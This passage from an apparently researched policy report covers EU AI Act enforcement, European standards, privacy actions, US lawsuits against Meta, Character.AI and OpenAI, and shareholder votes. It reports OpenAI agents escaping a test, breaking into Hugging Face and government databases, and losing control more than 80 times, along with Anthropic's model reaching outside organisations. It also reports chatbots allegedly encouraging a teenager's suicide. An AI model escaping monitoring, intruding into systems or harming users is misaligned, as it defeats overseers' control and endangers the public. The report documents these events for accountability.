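On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents, examine models, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If OpenAI kept taking in $10 billion a quarter, a fine of 3 per cent of its annual sales would be $1.2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

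The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions. The requests came weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations.

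Europe treated the Hugging Face attack differently from California, which had required no report. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the site's earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. Citing Euronews, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

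Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but legislators probably meant planned trials, not escapes. The Commission could argue instead that the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not fined any model developer under the Act.

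Advocates have moved from asking for rules to asking officials to enforce them. Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, SaferAI, a French non-profit, and other groups urged it to use them early, on the few companies with the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement. The Commission counted 145 staff across the office, 38 of them on AI safety, and has asked for 38 more. In November three other groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to let the office go as far as fines and removal from the market if companies' answers fall short. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims such as how much computing power a model used.

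Some advocates now have formal roles. A deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch co-chairs the forum that advises the Commission on the AI Act, together with a business representative. Nicolas Moës, vice-chair of the Act's scientific panel, used to run The Future Society. Both bodies only advise, but American safety groups have had no role as secure in Washington.

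### From law to technical standard

The Act tells makers of high-risk systems to manage risk and use suitable data, but not how. European law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which private bodies write. For AI the work falls to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, which set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in June 2021. A standard gains legal force in five steps:

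1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. The first one on AI dates from 2023, and the Commission revised it in 2025. It covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. Working groups in JTC 21 draft the standard.
3. The national standards bodies open the draft to public comment and then vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the result against the Act.
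5. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The standard has no legal effect before that point. From then on, a company that follows it is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can then withdraw the reference.

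Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards body. The European Trade Union Confederation, ETUC (2025), reported that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. Seven Commission officials follow the work but cannot vote. Four EU-funded organisations represent consumers, trade unions, small businesses and the environment. ANEC, the consumer body, has experts in every working group and receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not only on AI. ETUC gets €366,000. Other non-profits take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children online.

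Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that large technology companies dominate the committee and that outsiders cannot find out who its experts work for. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. The European Commission replied that, according to an internal questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. That figure combines four groups, so it doesn't show how many experts speak for the public. The Commission also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own advisers, because they would bar the companies that make AI systems and know most about them.

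The Ombudsman found no maladministration on 25 November 2026. She accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)).

JTC 21's current standards cover only high-risk systems, so the committee matters less for frontier models than the Code of Practice does. A civil society group that wants stricter rules on loss of control would gain little from years of JTC 21 meetings. Groups concerned with discrimination in hiring or lending have much more at stake in those standards.

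### Voluntary standards outside Europe

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Independent auditors certify companies against it, and Anthropic and Microsoft are among those certified. The US equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), but nobody certifies companies against it.

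A company can ignore ISO/IEC 42001 unless a law, a contract or a court gives it weight. The European Commission considered using the standard for the AI Act's rules on quality management but decided against it, because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently and have different aims. Certification under the standard therefore gives no presumption of compliance with the Act.

American states have been more willing to borrow voluntary standards. Colorado's 2024 act would have given a defence to companies that followed either document and corrected their own violations, but the state replaced the act before it took effect. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a similar defence to companies that follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. The law refers to the most recent version of the guidance, so the defence can change without a vote in the state if the White House tells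 NIST to rewrite the guidance, as the AI Action Plan did for the risk framework in 2025.

### Late standards and the digital omnibus

The Commission originally asked for the AI standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In October 2025 they asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts and allowed a standard to skip the final vote if public comments were favourable. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the end of 2026 as the new target. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was approved on 12 July 2026 and gained legal force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The high-risk duties had been due to begin ten weeks earlier.

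The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith blames the delay on the committee's size and diversity, the need for consensus, and requests for standards where no established practice exists. Such delays are common in European standards, and there is no good evidence that companies slowed the committee on purpose, though they did benefit from the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act, partly because the guidance wasn't ready. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed the digital omnibus, which would delay the high-risk duties until standards and other support were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest.

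The final law replaced that condition with fixed dates. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the member states on 29 June (Council of the EU (2026)). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started. According to its second recital, "delayed preparation of standards" had made compliance more burdensome than expected (European Union (2026)). Any further delay would need another law, even if the standards are late again.

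The argument about standards was reasonable, since a company cannot follow a standard that does not exist. But the high-risk duties would have applied to companies with or without standards, which only make compliance easier to prove. The delay leaves people whom an AI system rejects for a job or loan without the Act's protections for 16 more months.

The omnibus also softened other duties. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Under the new text, they need only support that understanding. Smaller companies can file simpler paperwork. The rules on general-purpose models kept their dates, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had predicted. As in Washington in 2025, advocates who worry about discrimination lost more than those who worry about catastrophe.

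### Regulators that changed AI products

European data protection authorities were already using the GDPR to change AI products before the AI Act applied.

The Italian authority acted first, ordering OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. It cited a data leak, the lack of an age check and the absence of a legal basis for training on personal information. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after explaining its use of data more clearly, asking Italian users to confirm their age and giving Europeans a form to object to training on their data. The order passes the first test of a constraint, because OpenAI had offered Italians none of these things before it. It does less well on the second, because the authority acted on its own initiative and not after a campaign. The authority also fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled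 the fine in March 2026, when the safeguards were still in place.

Advocates played a larger part in Meta's case. In May 2024 the company told European users that it would train AI on their public posts from 26 June. Max Schrems's group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries on 6 June. Eight days later Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which had already been questioning the company. Meta called this a step backwards for European innovation and held back its AI assistant in Europe. In the United States, where no such law applied, it kept training on public posts, which is strong evidence that it would have done the same in Europe.

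The pause lasted less than a year. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities said that developers could sometimes train on personal data without consent if they had a "legitimate interest" and respected people's rights. Meta then promised clearer notices and an easier way to object. The Irish regulator let Meta proceed, and on 23 May 2025 a German court refused to stop the training, which began four days later. noyb won a delay and better notices, but not its main demand, that Meta ask users for consent first.

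Musk's chatbot Grok has faced action over its training data and its pictures. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court because X, Musk's social network, was training Grok on Europeans' posts by default. X agreed within days to stop using posts collected between May and August, and made that promise permanent in September. The privacy group noyb filed its complaints after X had first agreed, so they did not cause the suspension. The promise did not cover later posts, and the regulator opened an inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

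The scandal began around New Year 2026, when people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot. Within two weeks X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. British and Californian officials were also investigating, so the change can't be credited to any one regulator. The Commission opened an investigation of X that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

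The scandal also changed the AI Act. The Commission's omnibus proposal had not mentioned sexual images, but legislators added a ban. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans systems made to produce such images, as well as general systems that can easily produce them and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That wording avoids one of xAI's objections to Minnesota's ban, that a company is liable whatever precautions it takes. The European ban, which also applies to xAI, took effect on 2 December 2026, two months after an American appeals court suspended Minnesota's similar law.

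### American pressure and withheld products

The Trump administration has opposed European technology rules since early 2025. In April 2025 American diplomats wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice. In December 2025, after the EU had fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States. Advocates who take their demands abroad can therefore face penalties at home or at the border. In July 2026, after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

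The pressure has not clearly changed the Act's rules on frontier models. The Code still included its safety chapter when it appeared three months after the diplomats' letter, and the Commission started enforcing the rules on schedule. The Commission delayed the high-risk duties, but many European companies and several governments also wanted the delay. Pressure may still affect how willing the Commission is to fine an American company, but nobody can judge that until it decides the first case. EU officials hope for an easier time now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, they have renewed their push for a global agreement on AI.

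Companies can also respond to a rule by leaving the market. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat two days later. Companies more often delay or withhold particular products. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU two months late in 2023, with new privacy controls, after the Irish regulator asked for more information. Apple held back most of its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025, citing competition rules. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, excludes companies and individuals based in the EU.

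These withdrawals constrain the companies by reducing their sales, but they also limit how far European rules spread. A company that can switch off a product country by country weakens the "Brussels effect", much as xAI's plan to suspend features only in Minnesota limited the reach of that state's law. Withholding a model from the European market also doesn't protect Europeans if the model escapes during testing. According to the November letter from The Future Society and its allies, AI systems that escaped their developers' control in 2026 attacked European computers.

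## Courts from 2023 to 2026: suits by families and states against Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI

Attorneys general and families sued social media companies, and then chatbot makers, without needing an AI law. They used consumer protection statutes and product liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries from defective products or missing warnings.

### The states' case against Meta

In October 2023 more than 40 attorneys general sued Meta, 33 of them together in a federal court in California. They said the company had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them compulsively and had misled the public about the risks. They also accused it of breaking a federal law that requires parental consent before a website collects data from children under 13.

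Section 230, which protects websites from most suits over users' posts, was the main obstacle, so the states sued over Meta's own conduct. Suppose a post about extreme dieting makes a girl ill. Section 230 bars her from suing Meta over the post because that claim treats Meta as the publisher of someone else's words. A claim that Meta never checked her age concerns how the company built its product, and a claim that Meta told parents the app was safer than it was concerns the company's own words.

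The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had accepted the design argument in 2021. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and the parents of boys killed in a car crash said it encouraged reckless driving. The court let them sue because their claim did not depend on anything a user had posted.

In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was hearing private suits against the social media companies, ruled that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and the lack of default limits on daily or night-time use. She allowed claims over weak age checks and parental controls.

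Meta lost repeatedly in court in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta's and Google's negligent product design had contributed to a girl's mental health problems. Meta's share of the damages was $4.2 million, according to Fortune (2026). The same month a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a suit by that state's attorney general, and in August a judge there ordered it to pay for a $567 million fund to repair harm to young people. In June Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the states' case without a trial. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal over Section 230 and declined to delay the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

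California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began presenting their case against Meta on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that the company had surveyed users about bullying, self-harm and violence, then published other figures that gave "a false impression of safety". Meta settled on 26 August.

### What Meta agreed to

Reports valued the settlement at $18 billion, of which Meta has promised about 70 per cent unconditionally. The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. Under it, Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar limits and pay similar sums (Bond, 2026, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Each year's guaranteed payment under the main agreement equals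 about two days of Meta's 2025 revenue.

According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) and Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, the company must:

- generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and shut them out from midnight to 6 a.m.
- cut notifications at night and during school hours
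- offer teenagers a feed that is not personalised, hide "like" counts by default, and drop filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- within a year, tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart to a set standard of accuracy

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and will report to a committee of up to six attorneys general from both parties. The public will see summaries. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Most of Meta's duties last ten years, though the audits last only five, according to The Next Web's *Meta is holding back $5.3bn*. Only the governments that signed the agreement can enforce it in court, but individuals and school districts can still pursue their own suits against Meta.

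If Meta's rivals match its terms, through a settlement, a law or verified voluntary changes, Meta must also tighten its daily limit and lengthen the night block. Meta published an open letter the same day urging YouTube and TikTok to join, as Vogel's account of the California effect would predict. Meta also protected itself against newcomers, since the condition can lapse if a similar app attracts at least five million teenagers who spend half an hour a day on it for four months in a row.

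The settlement clearly passes the first test of a constraint. Meta's existing accounts for teenagers reminded them to stop after an hour but did not make them stop. The two sides had negotiated for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), and Meta signed only after its last attempt to avoid a trial failed.

Advocates deserve some of the credit for the Meta settlement, though officials brought the case and negotiated the terms. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a child safety group, told Jackson (2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*) that the deal included many of the protections the group had fought for around the country.

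Some advocates wanted more from the Meta settlement, which leaves the endless feed in place. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta still earns its money by selling young people's attention to advertisers. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thought the settlement was weaker than what his own state was seeking, according to Fortune (2026).

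Others thought the states had gone too far. If a legislature limited the time teenagers could spend accessing lawful speech, the law might not survive a First Amendment challenge, and Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that private plaintiffs could not sue over the lack of such a limit. Meta agreed to terms that a court might never have ordered. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Bond that settlements avoid the constitutional checks that laws and agency rules normally go through. Derthick had a similar complaint about the tobacco settlement.

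### The first chatbot ruling

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024. The company runs Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of conversations with one of the characters. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed the company's technology.

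Section 230 is a weaker defence for chatbot companies because their own systems write the words. Character Technologies relied instead on the First Amendment and argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could defend its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count as expression.

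The company also argued that product liability covers things, not ideas. In 1991, for example, the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who were poisoned after relying on its encyclopedia of mushrooms. Conway allowed the claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The same distinction had allowed the social media cases to proceed.

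In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms they did not disclose. The settlement ended Garcia's case before any appeals court had considered Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges. The same month Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

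In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that nobody intervened even though OpenAI's own systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. They also alleged that the company had rushed safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, to release it ahead of a rival.

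The Raines claimed defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. Besides damages, they asked for age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that Adam had violated its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

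Advocates were directly involved in many of the private suits. Tech Justice Law, a non-profit that litigates against technology companies, worked on both Garcia's and the Raines' cases. It and other lawyers filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California's courts, then four more on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The state's courts are handling many of these cases together. Commercial law firms filed other suits. Edelson, which represented the Raines, also filed *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). A proposed class action over children's data began in federal court on 13 October.

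The families' cases raise the question of whether an AI company is liable when it releases a model after too little testing. This matters to the groups that worry most about catastrophe, though none of them filed any of these suits.

### Safeguards that followed the suits

Character.AI and OpenAI both added protections for young users soon after families sued them, while also under pressure from officials and the press.

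| When | Safeguard | Suit shortly before | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI directs users who mention self-harm to a helpline and reminds them how long they have been chatting | Garcia, the same week | press coverage of Sewell Setzer's death |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for under-18s and promises parental controls | a suit by Texas families, days earlier | an investigation by the Texas attorney general |
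| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls, including alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress | Raine, a month earlier | a federal inquiry; a warning from the attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for under-18s | several families' suits, still pending | the same inquiry; a new California law on companion chatbots; a bill in Congress to ban them for minors |
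| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT | Raine and at least seven others | the same inquiry; state laws |

The evidence that lawsuits led companies to change their products is strongest for OpenAI's parental controls. ChatGPT had been available for almost three years without them when the Raines sued. OpenAI promised them that day, gave details a week later and launched them by the end of the next month. It also admitted that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, one of the dangers the Raines had described.

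The suits are a weaker explanation for Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors. The company ended the chats more than a year after Garcia sued, when legislators were already acting against them, and its announcement mentioned questions from regulators. Meta's conduct also suggests that a company can change its chatbots without being sued over them. In August 2025, after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, the company began training them to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm with them.

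But the families' cases also helped create the other pressures. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate committee in September 2025, and Altman announced OpenAI's plan to estimate users' ages the same day. Without the suits, few officials would have known what the chatbots had said to Garcia's and Raine's sons. Advocacy by bereaved families and their lawyers therefore probably contributed to most of these changes, though nobody can say how many would have come later anyway.

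### Nine states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. James Uthmeier, its Republican attorney general, accused the company and Altman of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about ChatGPT's dangers, according to Fortune (2026). He sued under the state's consumer protection act and common law. Florida was already criminally investigating the company over a fatal shooting.

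On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Seven of their attorneys general were Republicans, while a Republican White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI. The eight shared lawyers and copied long passages from one another's complaints, but each sued in its own courts under its own law, as the states had done with General Motors in the 1970s.

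Their main claim is deception. They say OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged suicide and violence, fed delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also object that OpenAI rated the app suitable for children of 12 or 13 and broke a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. In a second group of claims, the states say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. As in the case against Meta, they also say the company built its product to create dependence, here by making the chatbot flatter its users and imitate human feelings.

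These are mostly parents' concerns, but the complaints also cover AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against a user's wishes. The complaints cite OpenAI's admissions after the Hugging Face attack. Iowa added a separate claim about how the company tests its agents.

State consumer protection laws generally allow fines and court orders. In the October suits, the states reportedly also ask judges to restrict models that improve themselves unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned, meaning that they reliably act as intended. That demand comes from the AI safety movement, and it fits poorly in a consumer case because customers don't use models still in development. The states would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI's public promises about safety also covered its research.

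According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), OpenAI said it wants policies that apply to the whole industry. It also said that its model for teenagers limits content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average. If that figure is right, the comparison with social media is weaker, since Meta agreed to limit teenagers to two hours. But even with a low average, a small number of teenagers could still talk to the chatbot for hours.

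### California v. OpenAI

California's suit is the closest any state has come to asking a court to regulate frontier AI research. Rob Bonta, the Democratic attorney general, filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

The attack lasted about two and a half days, and its other targets included foreign government databases that held health information. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while it trains and tests them, and it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

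The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the state says OpenAI broke it by misleading the public with promises of secure test environments and constant monitoring. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI allegedly never put in place the continuous monitoring called for in its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as health or safety. The state says that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

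Bonta wants four things:

- an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices
- abatement, which means removing the nuisance, usually at the defendant's expense
- the surrender of any profits from the practices in question
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its business arm

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions.

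Although the complaint's first page does not cite SB 53, the state could still invoke it through the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. The monitoring failure Bonta describes might breach SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. But the state would then face the gaps in SB 53 that excused OpenAI from reporting the attack, whereas a deception claim requires no death, injury or catastrophe.

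The choice of law also affects the size of the penalties. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe a combined $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for one violation. If it counted misleading statements, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge had counted the misleading documents the company sent out.

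Bonta's office investigated on its own authority, and no advocacy group brought the case, but researchers and insiders supplied some of the evidence. METR had described the agents' conduct in its report, and the complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded information from OpenAI about the breach, according to that office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

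The public learned of the 80 incidents because OpenAI had to answer the attorney general's questions. The state and OpenAI dispute how much more the company must reveal. Bonta sent a subpoena on 30 September. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state says it received mostly public material and a few dozen redacted documents. If the case survives OpenAI's first objections, the state can demand internal papers and question employees under oath. In the 1990s, the tobacco companies' own documents damaged them as much as any verdict did.

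### What California has to prove

The nuisance claim is the hardest because the state must show harm to a public right, and Hugging Face is a private company that can sue for its own losses. Bonta therefore relies on harm that might come next. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint mentions power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. Judges can stop a threatened nuisance before it does damage, but they usually want evidence that harm is likely. Eighty losses of control in testing are better evidence than a theory about future AI, though most of them may have harmed nobody.

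Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing that it poisoned children. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply nuisance law to the sale of lawful products and threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. California has an advantage over Oklahoma because it is suing over how OpenAI ran its own tests, which is more like a factory's pollution than a company's sales.

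OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack, so the dispute will be over whether missing safeguards caused it. OpenAI can argue that similar escapes disclosed by Anthropic and Meta suggest that even careful laboratories cannot yet contain their models. The state can answer that OpenAI missed weeks of warning signs and that a company which cannot contain a model should not test it with its safeguards removed. For the nuisance claim, Bonta must also connect past failures to a continuing danger, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards. In 2021 a California judge rejected local governments' nuisance claims against opioid makers, largely because they had not shown that the companies' marketing caused improper prescriptions.

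The deception claim avoids much of this difficulty because, under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, not that anyone relied on them or lost money. But a win on deception alone might not make testing safer, because OpenAI could comply by promising less, as it can under SB 53.

A judge who sided with the state on nuisance would have to decide what safe testing requires. An order to use "adequate safeguards" would be too vague to enforce, while a detailed one could be out of date within months because models change quickly. In *Juliana*, the appeals court refused to supervise a national climate plan for similar reasons. California is asking for less, since its suit concerns one company's test environments, monitoring and reports. Judges have also long supervised polluting factories and unsafe workplaces with the help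 of outside experts.

The Meta settlement suggests how a court could avoid writing the technical rules itself. It sets a few measurable duties, gives an auditor access to the company's systems and lets the states return to the judge if the company fails to meet those duties. METR had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, but an auditor appointed under a court order could judge them without the company's consent.

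## Shareholders, charity law and voluntary promises from 2023 to 2026

Advocates also took their demands to shareholders. A campaigner who owns shares in Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft can put a request to the other shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders, but OpenAI had started as a charity, so its critics could turn to charity law instead.

### How a shareholder proposal works

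A shareholder proposal is a request of up to 500 words that a company has to print in the papers it sends investors before its annual meeting. Anyone who has held $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, or $25,000 for one year, can submit a proposal. Most ask for a report. Even a majority vote usually doesn't bind the board, though directors who ignore the result may lose support when they next stand for election.

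Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules let companies leave out some shareholder proposals, such as those about ordinary business decisions. Until 2025, a company that wanted to do so asked the SEC's staff to confirm that the staff would not recommend enforcement action, as Morgan Lewis' *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Announces Major Changes to Rule 14a-8* (2025) explains. The staff often refused. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), Amazon made twelve such requests in 2025. The staff agreed to five, sponsors withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote.

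In November 2025 the staff stopped judging nearly all such requests for the 2026 season. A company could still get a letter of no objection, based only on its own statement that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. Amazon left out seven proposals in 2026, and none went to a vote. One concerned the AI and cloud services Amazon sells to governments, and an earlier proposal on that subject won 16.8 per cent of the vote in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS*. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026) reported that five investor groups asked shareholders in April to vote out four directors over the exclusions.

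The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) suspended all of the staff's replies on 14 August until further notice. Companies must still notify the SEC when they exclude a proposal, but an investor who objects now has to sue, which costs far more than a $2,000 stake.

Few other big technology companies took advantage of the change. Glass Lewis counts one exclusion notice from Alphabet in 2026 and none from Meta. The number of shareholder proposals submitted across the market fell from 951 to about 789, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), but environmental and social proposals were already declining before the change.

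### How investors voted on AI

Every AI proposal that reached a vote at the five companies failed, and the boards opposed all the proposals below. The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. In *Meta AGM Results*, corpgov calculated Meta's percentages. Microsoft (2025) published its own figures, and PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC* gives Apple's 2024 result.

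| Meeting | Request | Sponsor | Votes in favour | Estimate without founders' ten-vote shares | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | AFL-CIO, a union federation | 37.5% | none exist | said a report could reveal its plans |
| Apple, 2025 | report on data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | 11.6% | none exist | opposed |
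| Amazon, 2025 | explain how it will meet climate goals while building data centres for AI | Amazon Employees for Climate Justice | 20.1% | none exist | opposed |
| Microsoft, 2025 | report on data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 13.4% | none exist | opposed |
| Microsoft, 2025 | assess whether it prevents customers from using AI and cloud services to violate human rights | investors with 58 co-filers | 26.3% | none exist | had already cut off one military customer |
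| Meta, 2026 | report on data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 10.2% | 32.9% | opposed |
| Alphabet, 2026 | report on data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% | 37.6% | said existing oversight was enough |
| Alphabet, 2026 | report on AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 28.6% | said its AI principles covered the risk |
| Alphabet, 2026 | report on how it handles users' and cloud customers' data | Zevin Asset Management, for two investors | 6.0% | 18.5% | cited its privacy rules |
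| Alphabet, 2026 | put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | pension plan of the United Church of Canada | 3.7% | 11.5% | cited a new risk committee |

Apple's investors had no AI proposal to vote on in 2026, and Microsoft's next meeting is on 8 December.

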